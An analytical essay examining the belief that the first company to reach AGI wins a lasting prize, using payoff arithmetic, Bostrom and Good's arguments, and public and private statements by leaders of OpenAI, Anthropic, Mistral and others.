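# The belief that the first company to reach AGI wins, and how it drives the AI race

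## What the belief claims and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some people who work on AGI or write about it hold the decisive-prize belief, which is that the first company to succeed will gain profits or power that no rival can later contest. If this is true, coming second is close to worthless, and companies have a reason to hurry even when it is dangerous. If it is false, several firms will end up selling AGI like any other expensive product, and a three-month delay for safety tests would cost a company roughly three months of sales.

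The opposite expectation is commoditization, in which rival products become near substitutes and prices fall until no seller keeps a large margin. In economic terms, the disagreement is about whether a lab will earn monopoly rents (the extra profit of being the only seller) or have to sell at close to marginal cost (the cost of serving one more customer). The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that even a freely published idea takes time and effort to copy, so its originator has no competitors for a while. This is a first-mover advantage, a term that covers any benefit of getting somewhere before others, whether brief or lasting. The decisive-prize belief makes the much stronger claim that the first company will never have competitors.

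### Where the finish line is

The belief that the first company to reach AGI wins depends on what counts as AGI, and there is little agreement on that. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

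The gap between these definitions stopped being academic in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Suppose they are right. Then the simplest form of the belief looks shaky, because in late November Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) still listed Meta, Google and Anthropic beside OpenAI as companies spending heavily on more capable systems. (Admittedly, two or three months is not long to wait for an economic empire.)

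Someone who holds the belief can answer that the race is really to superintelligence, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". But superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold either, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead define the goal of the race by the advantage itself. They argue that a race needs a clear goal state (there is no such thing as a GDP race), and that any AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate its rivals can serve as one. But if "AGI" just means whatever level of AI gives its owner a lasting advantage, the decisive-prize belief is true by definition and no evidence can bear on it. The belief can be tested only if AGI is defined by a capability, separately from the advantage it is predicted to bring.

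Most of the companies in the race are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best level available. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, makes Google's Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, hired Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead its Meta Superintelligence Labs. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started a competitor called xAI, which makes Grok.

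### Three claims, and some arithmetic

The decisive-prize belief packs together three claims that can come apart:

- The prize is enormous.
- Most of it goes to whoever is first.
- The lead lasts.

It is easy to argue for one of these claims and assume the others without arguing for them. For example, a forecast that AI will add trillions to the world economy supports only the claim about size.

Suppose two firms are trying to build AGI, which will bring in 100 units of profit, one a month for 100 months. If the first firm to build it keeps the whole market, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. If the rival instead catches up after four months and the two split the market equally from then on, the first firm earns 4 units alone plus half of the remaining 96, for a total of 52, and the second earns 48. The total profit is still 100, but the value of being first, meaning the difference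 between the two firms' profits, has dropped from 100 to 4.

| What happens | First firm | Second firm | Value of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims hold | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The whole prize is only 1 unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The lead lasts, but the leader only ever holds 55% of the market | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| The rival catches up after four months and they share | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| The same, but competition then cuts monthly profits by nine-tenths | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4 |

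The bottom row shows commoditization. Price competition makes both firms far poorer but leaves the value of being first unchanged at four months of profit. Those four months are now nearly half of everything the leader will ever earn, so a firm that expects AI models to become cheap and interchangeable may still hurry. But it has much less to gain by hurrying than a firm that expects to keep the whole 100.

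How much a firm should risk in order to win follows from the right-hand column. Write W for what the first firm gets, L for what the second gets, and Δp for the extra chance of finishing first that comes from some shortcut, such as skipping a round of safety tests. The shortcut is worth Δp × (W − L). If skipping the tests raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it is worth 10 units when the winner takes and keeps everything, and 0.4 units when the rival needs only four months to catch up. A firm that puts the expected cost of an accident at 2 units would skip the tests in the winner-take-all race and run them in the four-month one. (The four months are an illustration. How long real leads last is an empirical matter.)

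### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that a lead in AI could be permanent, even though people copy software all the time, owes much of its plausibility to an argument by the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement: AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

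Good opened by claiming that the survival of mankind depends on building the machine early, an argument that doesn't involve companies. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's later essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the passage with that condition, though many retellings drop it. Good also thought the machine would probably be built in the twentieth century.

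In chapter 5 of his 2014 book, Bostrom considers what an intelligence explosion would mean for rivals, and asks whether a single AI project could get so far ahead that it dictates the future. He calls the position it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A milder definition, a lead large enough for its holder to prevent all rivals from challenging it, suits companies better.

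In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises Bostrom's chapter, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. In Bostrom's historical examples, that gap ran from a few months to a few years, which is a small lead at ordinary rates of progress. If an AI's capability doubles once a year, a rival four months behind has about four-fifths of the leader's capability. But if capability doubles every month, the same rival has one-sixteenth. So a rival could start its own intelligence explosion before the leader's has finished and still be far less capable when the leader's ends.

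Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest section of the same post that new technologies usually spread. He argued that a small group with a better tool still does less research than everyone else combined, unless the tool is extraordinarily good, and that the group normally sells or leases the tool because it is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends a hundred billion dollars would still need a jump of about 100-fold.

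The two men disagree about less than it first seems. In the comments, Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. But he doubted that the changes would be that fast, and if they were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

### Profits or power

Bostrom wrote about world domination, but the belief also has an economic version, closer to most executives' concern with profit margins, in which the first company to reach AGI earns profits that competitors cannot compete away. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses its title phrase for a state in which feedback widens an economic lead faster than imitation and investment can close it. In the strategic version, the winner gains power over other people, including governments. *Strategic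 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a nearly extreme form of this version, in which whoever reaches AGI first in effect ends the military, geopolitical and economic sovereignty of whoever comes second.

Getting from profits to power takes a further step. In the usual account, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, AGI automates most labour and speeds up research, and the resulting massive economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority. That is easier to picture for a state than for a company, which has no army. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with taking the world's resources.

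A strategic advantage also depends on who controls the AI once it exists. Grace observes that all the copies of one AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, if many different customers were running them for their own ends. A company that sells access to its best model may get very rich, but it gives some of the power to its customers. A company that keeps the model in-house and uses it to develop the next one is following the path Bostrom described. Companies face this choice now. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang wrote in November 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all labs, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

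### Hope of winning and fear of a rival

The difference W − L can be large because winning is very good or because losing is very bad. A firm that expects 100 for first place and 0 for second has the same incentive to cut corners as a firm that expects 0 for first place and −100 for second. But the first firm can drop out and give up only the prize, while the second can't avoid the loss by dropping out.

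In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk gave a fear-based reason for OpenAI. He said that if everyone has AI powers, then no small set of individuals can have "AI superpower". Governments reason this way too. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not join it. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

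The distinction between hope and fear affects what could stop a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They warn that only the order of these numbers is meaningful. Hope is the gain from 3 to 4 that a side makes by racing when its rival holds back, and fear is the gain from 0 to 2 that it makes by racing when its rival races. If the hope is removed, so that a lone racer gets less than 3, racing is no longer the best reply to restraint, and each side needs only good grounds to think the other will hold back. If the hope remains, those same grounds are a reason to race.

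The fear of losing, like the hope of winning, depends on the claim that the lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that without a decisive advantage at the end, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", since the losers may catch up in time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives another reason to fear letting a rival go first. In most risky ventures, a firm that waits can learn from the rival's accident, but if the accident is a global catastrophe, waiting protects nobody, and the firm has also given up its chance of winning.

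### From belief to behaviour

Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a firm would choose if no rival could overtake it. In the suspected causal chain, a company's leader holds the decisive-prize belief, which raises the stakes of losing, so the company develops faster or takes more risk. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that needs six months of extra work after the rest of an AI system is finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one.

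The belief need not be true to have these effects. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the accuracy of such claims "somewhat beside the point", because developers who think that winning decides the fate of humanity will spend more on research than they otherwise would. The paper also argues that frontier companies neglect the safety research needed to deal with catastrophic risks. Whether the belief is true still matters in the longer run, because a leading company whose rivals keep catching up within months has a reason to stop believing it.

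What leaders say in private and what they spend money on are better evidence of whether they hold the belief than what they say in public. Public talk of an enormous prize requires little commitment and helps them raise money and recruit staff, while contracts and budgets cost money. Whether the stakes of losing really are that high depends on how long leads last. The evidence on this includes economic models, the fates of first movers in other industries, and how quickly AI labs have matched each other so far.

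Formal models and experiments have both been used to study how high stakes affect the way competitors behave. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and in the experiments people compete for prizes. Company behaviour is the most direct evidence but the hardest to interpret. A lab that shortens its safety tests may be chasing a decisive prize or trying to avoid losing customers next quarter, and outsiders can't tell which. The most useful comparison is between companies that face similar competitors but expect very different prizes.

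## What leaders of AI companies have said in public

Executives of AI companies readily say in public that the rewards of AGI will be enormous. They say less about whether the first company to reach it will get most of those rewards and keep them, and some of their statements suggest it won't. Altman has compared AGI to a cheap component that everyone will use. Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, but he meant a United States lead over China. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, doubts that AGI is something anyone can finish building.

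### Altman on who gets the money

In Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, Altman compared OpenAI with Xerox PARC, a research centre whose work someone had valued at 30 trillion dollars. He hoped that OpenAI's work would enable "300-trillion dollars of value for other companies" and that OpenAI would capture some of it. (The world produces a little over 100 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year.) PARC is famous for ideas that made other companies rich, so it is an odd model for anyone who expects the inventor to keep the profits.

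This is a very strong version of the claim about size, and it gives most of the money to people outside OpenAI. But it doesn't rule out a sole winner among the labs. The labs first split the gains from AGI with the rest of the economy, then split their own part with each other. If they kept only 1% of $300 trillion, that would still be $3 trillion, and one lab might get all of it.

In March 2025, Altman gave an interview to Stratechery, a newsletter on the business strategy of technology companies (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years, he picked the website. He expected AGI, like the transistor, to be abundant and cheap, to spread into everything, and on its own to "not be a differentiator".

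He then named three things that could set a company apart. One was a giant internet business selling a bundle of services. Another was the cheapest way of running models, which depends on chips, data centres and energy. The last was doing the best research and producing the best models, though he thought most models "except the very, very leading edge" would quickly become commodities.

That exception leaves some room for the decisive-prize belief, which concerns the most advanced models. Someone could agree that last year's models are nearly worthless and still expect the first AGI to beat everything else permanently. The comparison with the transistor is harder to reconcile with the belief, because Altman applied it to AGI itself.

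He did expect a lead in signing up users to last. In his plan, people have a personal AI that gets to know them over the years, and they use their OpenAI account to access it in other companies' services. A customer with ten years of history in one assistant has a good reason not to switch, even if a rival's model is slightly better. The advantage therefore goes to the company that signs people up early, which need not be the one that builds AGI first. A firm that believes this will still hurry to release products.

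Altman's ranking suited OpenAI because it put first what the company already did best. He guessed that ChatGPT had made OpenAI the biggest company founded since Facebook. But he also told Stratechery that he had wanted to run an AGI research lab and never thought he was signing up to run a big consumer internet company, so he would presumably have preferred to say that the model was worth more.

Three months later, Altman told an audience of startup founders that in 10 or 20 years, unless something went hugely wrong, "we all have like unimaginable super intelligence", and that there had never been a better time to start a company, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He was again describing an enormous prize, but one that everyone would share. Encouraging people to start companies would be terrible advice if he expected the first lab to reach superintelligence to take over the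 economy.

### A lasting lead for a country

The passage from an AI executive that comes closest to the full belief is about countries. In January 2025, the week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the United States should keep advanced AI chips out of China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that both countries would have this AI unless China was denied the chips, in which case only the United States and its allies would. Since AI systems can help make smarter ones, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

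Amodei has argued, with hedges, that whoever has the AI first would gain a commanding lead on the world stage and might keep it. He called it unclear whether this one-sided world would last, and spoke only of "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. His interview with ChinaTalk also began with a question about how rapid AI progress could turn into national power.

Amodei's argument needs a much stronger assumption to work for a single company. The feedback would be the same, since a lab can use its own AI to build better AI. But the lead in his argument lasts partly because the rival can't get chips. Anthropic can't impose an export ban on OpenAI, and Amodei wrote in the same passage that multiple American companies would definitely have the millions of chips they needed. For one company's lead to become permanent, the company would have to pull away from rivals that have similar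 hardware and are running the same process a few months behind. That is possible if progress becomes fast enough, as in Bostrom's argument.

Other parts of the essay suggest that leads between companies are short and hard to keep. Amodei wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Most of these improvements cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a very few by a factor of 10. He expected American and Chinese labs to soon adopt whatever DeepSeek had discovered that they hadn't. He also judged that DeepSeek's model came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, and he gave this as a reason not to be too impressed by it.

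Amodei was also confident that the prize for companies would be large. He said that when a lab finds a way to halve the cost of training a model, it spends the same money on a smarter model instead, "because the value of what's at the end of the curve is so high". A lab would have this reason to spend heavily even if it expected to share a very large market with three others rather than be the sole winner.

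Amodei did expect the number of competitors to fall. R1 got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes. Labs had only just started to use it at scale for this purpose, so several companies could build good reasoning models on small budgets. Amodei thought this would soon stop being true as everyone spent more. But even if the poorer labs dropped out, that wouldn't give whoever is first a special advantage, and the remaining labs could go on competing for years.

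404 Media read the essay as an ultimatum in which either an all-powerful American-owned AI or an all-powerful Chinese-owned one dominates the world. Amodei's own wording was more hedged, but this reading raises the question of who the American owner would be. The current owners are private companies that compete with each other, and Amodei's argument for export controls doesn't depend on which of them comes out ahead. Quoting his "durable advantage" line as evidence that he expects Anthropic to win everything adds an inference he didn't make.

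### Mensch, Musk and Hassabis

Mensch disagrees with an earlier step in the argument than the others do. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that the big technology companies had a "very religious" fascination with AGI, as Fortune (2024) reported. He came closer to giving an argument in January 2026, when he said in an interview excerpted in Global Advisors' *Quote* (2026) that businesses are complex systems and that no single abstraction like AGI can solve their problems. He called AGI "a north star", meaning a direction in which to keep improving a system.

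Arthur Mensch, the CEO of Mistral, called AGI a north star on *Who Wins if AI Models Commoditize?* (2026), a Big Technology Podcast episode about what happens to the industry if all the leading models perform equally well. If he is right, there will be no moment when one company has AGI and the rest don't, so no company can gain a lasting advantage by getting there first.

He also said, in a talk at the École Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, that there was "still plenty of time to work on AI". He said AI developers know how to build systems that help with coding, but not yet ones that understand people, robots or the physics of materials. Progress in materials science or quantum physics, he said, would require finding data and simulators for each field. If he is right, a company that masters coding has no great head start in materials science, and different companies could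 win in different fields.

The obvious reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could do all this work itself, including finding the data and building the simulators. That is what Good's argument about a machine that designs better machines would predict. Mensch's remarks about the limits of existing systems don't refute it, because the decisive-prize belief is about systems that don't exist yet. His view also happens to be the one that a smaller challenger needs its customers and investors to hold. (It would be strange for the head of Mistral to announce that the market leader was about to take everything.)

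Musk's remarks are easier to misread as saying that the first company wins. In the same week as Mensch's comments, Musk said that AI able to match or outdo people was probably coming soon, according to Fortune. That is a claim about timing, and someone could believe it and still expect several companies to be selling AGI soon afterward. Musk's 2015 worry about "AI superpower" is more relevant, since it makes sense only if a small group could get overwhelming power. But he didn't say that being first would be enough to secure that power.

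In September 2026, Musk and Hassabis both endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. All three may still expect a decisive prize, although people who think they are about to win everything don't usually ask for a slower race. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, both sides are better off if neither races than if both do, so executives who think that losing would be a disaster might want a joint slowdown more than anyone.

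The same article notes that no lab has defined "winning" in a filing, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have published no market share targets for 2027. A lead on a benchmark, a cheaper model that businesses use and a workplace assistant connected to a company's own software would each count as a win, but only a few kinds of win would stop rivals from trying again the following year.

### OpenAI's rejection of a sole winner

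In 2026, OpenAI talked less about reaching AGI and more about who would have power over it. Altman signed new company principles in April, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found more political than the 2018 Charter. TechRadar noted that the principles mention AGI only in passing, although eleven months earlier Altman had written on his blog that "we are past the event horizon". In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI wrote that it did not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra he worried that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

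On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published a statement called *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI says it wants a competitive industry with room for many successful companies, and rejects the idea that "one company should emerge as the sole winner".

OpenAI says that many companies *can* succeed, which is a weak forecast, and that one company *should not* be the only winner, which is a preference. This doesn't plainly reject the decisive-prize belief, because OpenAI doesn't say that the first company to reach superintelligence would be unable to shut out the rest.

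Some of the statement fits better with the view that this could happen. One of its arguments for commercial competition is that it "helps prevent a concentration of power", and there would be little to prevent if the technology spread by itself. Altman's transistor comparison from the year before had suggested that it would. Few people lie awake worrying that someone will get control of the world's transistors. (A few do worry about who makes them. Altman told Stratechery in the same interview that he was concerned about America's dependence on Taiwan, so a component can be cheap and everywhere while its production stays in very few hands.)

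The main proposal in the November statement would also make a permanent lead less likely. OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with the limits rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. If every lab has to stop at the same limit, recursive self-improvement can't turn a short lead into a long one. Even if progress is very fast, a lab that is four months ahead would reach the limit first and have to wait, and its rival would catch up four months later.

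OpenAI gives a different reason. It argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI (one that reliably has the goals its developers intended) if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman wrote in a post accompanying the statement that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. The proposal doesn't prove that he expects a decisive prize, though someone who expected one and didn't like it could very reasonably propose the same thing.

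OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it wants common standards so that careful labs don't fall behind. The statement fits either view, because a pause sets a company back whether or not the first to reach superintelligence wins for good, and OpenAI doesn't say how large the setback was.

In these statements, OpenAI withdraws the idea that a sole winner would be desirable, if it ever held it, but leaves open whether there will be one. Altman's 2025 forecast that AGI would be cheap and abundant and would set nobody apart contradicts the belief more directly, but the November statement doesn't repeat it.

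The statement does not extend its rejection of a sole winner to countries. It treats commercial and national competition separately, describes the most capable AI systems as vital to countries' security and competitiveness, and says that developers must keep competing on both fronts. Altman had gone further at the UN Security Council on 23 September, where, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he said that no one person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. This was also a claim about what should happen, not about what will.

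### Who was listening

| Statement | Audience | Is the prize enormous? | Does the first company take most of it? | Does its lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | US policymakers | Yes | Claimed for a country, as a possibility | Claimed for a country, as a possibility |
| Altman to Stratechery, March 2025 | Readers interested in business | Yes | No, AGI will be cheap and common | Perhaps, for whoever has the users |
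| Altman in The Singju Post, June 2025 | Startup founders | Yes | No, everyone gets superintelligence | Not addressed |
| Mensch on the Big Technology Podcast, January 2026 | Readers and listeners interested in business | Not as a single prize | No, AGI is only a direction | Not addressed |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | The public, governments and other labs | Yes | Opposed, with no prediction | Not addressed |

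These statements suited their audiences. Startup founders are potential OpenAI customers and would not want to hear that it planned to own the economy. Diplomats want to hear that no company will dominate their countries. Amodei was making a case to the American government, and the export controls he wanted would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. None of this shows that anyone was lying, but the statements are much better evidence of what these leaders want others to believe than of what they believe themselves.

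Remarks that do the least to serve the speaker's interests are the best evidence of what the speaker believes. Amodei's comment that several American companies would have enough chips didn't make Anthropic look like the inevitable winner, and his case for export controls didn't need it. Altman's prediction that most models would commoditize makes the research that OpenAI raises money for sound less valuable. These remarks are modest evidence that in early 2025 both men expected serious competition between labs to continue, but they don't show what either man thought would happen if one lab's AI began to improve itself very quickly.

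Saying that a worse rival would otherwise reach AGI first can also give an executive an excuse for nearly any amount of hurry. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak. He sees the race as a product of the companies' own choices. Altman similarly warned at the same session that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", as Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) reports.

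Public statements may also affect the race. If Anthropic and Google believed that OpenAI did not want to be the sole winner, they would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to cut corners. But a company that did want to be the sole winner would benefit from saying the same thing, because rivals who relax are easier to beat, so the other labs have good reason to discount OpenAI's assurance. They can put a bit more trust in OpenAI's decision, announced in the same statement, to publish figures on its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI called these figures competitively sensitive, and a company that hoped to take everyone by surprise would probably have kept them secret.

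## What the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote and said in private

In private, OpenAI's founders wrote about AGI as something that one company might win, and they feared Google, which had bought Hassabis's lab, DeepMind, in 2014. Their emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and both sides released the ones that helped their case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, and its compiler checked each one for accuracy. There is less evidence about Anthropic's founders. It consists mostly of interviews they gave later, plus one pitch to investors that reached the press.

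### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to the court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

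Altman assumed that it matters who gets there first, and he didn't explain why. He may have worried that nobody could ever catch up with Google, or only that later companies would copy the habits it set. A month later he proposed that the new lab "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it. A committee like that makes sense only if the first general AI leaves its owner with a lot to decide. Its decisions would hardly matter if several other companies were about to build one too.

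Musk already strongly disliked DeepMind. Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a November 2015 email in which he proposed calling the lab Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". By February 2016 he was more worried. When Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

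Three days earlier, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though maybe not 50%. Those odds were enough for him to ask for "a high sense of urgency", which makes sense if he thought losing would be a catastrophe.

The contest was expensive from the start. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole staff "massive counteroffers", and the lab raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each the next day. Musk had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. By OpenAI's count, which Fortune (2024) reported, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. (Extreme mental stress apparently had a budget.)

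The founders also had the intelligence explosion in mind. In January 2016, Hassabis warned Musk that giving AI away as open source, which OpenAI was then promoting, was "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, partly agreed. He thought OpenAI should become less open as AGI got closer, because in a hard takeoff, meaning a very sudden intelligence explosion, openness could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

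Two months later, Brockman drafted an answer for Wired saying that many AIs with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk approved that too. The two positions are hard to combine, because if OpenAI kept its science secret when it mattered most, one lab would have the best AI, at least for a while, and everyone else would have to rely on that lab's good intentions.

### From a nonprofit to a fight over control

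A nonprofit might be trustworthy with AGI, but Musk worried that it would move too slowly to get there first. In December 2016, he emailed colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because its sense of urgency was lower. Field lists this email among the trial exhibits. It is good evidence of what he thought because he was writing to people outside OpenAI and because it undercuts his later lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose.

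In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever explained what winning would take. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

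Initial conditions are worth this much trouble only if their effects last, so Sutskever was close to the decisive-prize belief, this time with OpenAI as the winner. But he was also asking for money from a man who was paying for much of the lab, and some of his forecasts were rosy. (He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.)

OpenAI says the founders and Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit company was the next step. They then disagreed over who would control it. One proposed division of the shares gave Musk 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, according to Field. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. He had in mind about 12 members, or 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would have a quarter of the influence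 on the larger board.

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over it. They added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

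This is the best evidence that some of OpenAI's founders sincerely thought AGI could give one person enormous power, because sending the email put something they wanted at risk. They told Musk in the same email that joining forces with him gave them their best chance of success. Nine minutes later he replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. (He had already held back a quarterly donation of $5 million in August.)

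Sutskever and Brockman were already worried about dictatorship before they wrote the email. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the lab, had noted in late August that they would not agree to any one person having absolute control of AGI. A cynic could still read the email as a quarrel over shares and job titles, and Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

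They also admitted that they had not pushed on control earlier because they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Since success "seemed so hubristic", they had "not been seriously considering" what it would mean for the world. Their belief that AGI would decide the future evidently did not stop them from spending weeks negotiating over shares.

### Billions per year

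After the talks collapsed, the founders kept the nonprofit, which left them short of money. On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He warned that without immediate and dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance".

Of all the founders' emails, this one comes closest to the full decisive-prize belief, but it rested on thin evidence. Musk was reacting to a chart of papers submitted to a conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the leading universities. Brockman pointed out that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. Musk also had a reason to present OpenAI's prospects as poor, because that made his proposal that OpenAI become part of Tesla, his car company, more attractive.

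Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, gave him a better argument. He wrote that rivals could copy any published improvement in algorithms "almost immediately", so progress depended mainly on computing power, data and infrastructure. Google, then worth about $800 billion, could pay for these, but OpenAI couldn't. By publishing its research, OpenAI might even be helping Google for free.

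If Karpathy was right, Google would win because it was rich, and it wouldn't much matter who had an idea first. This differs from the belief that the first company to reach AGI wins, but a poorer lab that holds Karpathy's view will behave similarly, raising as much money as it can and publishing less.

Brockman replied to Musk that evening, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called the lab's "biggest tool", and said that OpenAI needed to communicate this outlook. The statement was therefore partly a plan for the lab's reputation, though he may well have meant it too. OpenAI's Charter included a related promise that April.

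Musk left the board in February. In December he told the other founders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

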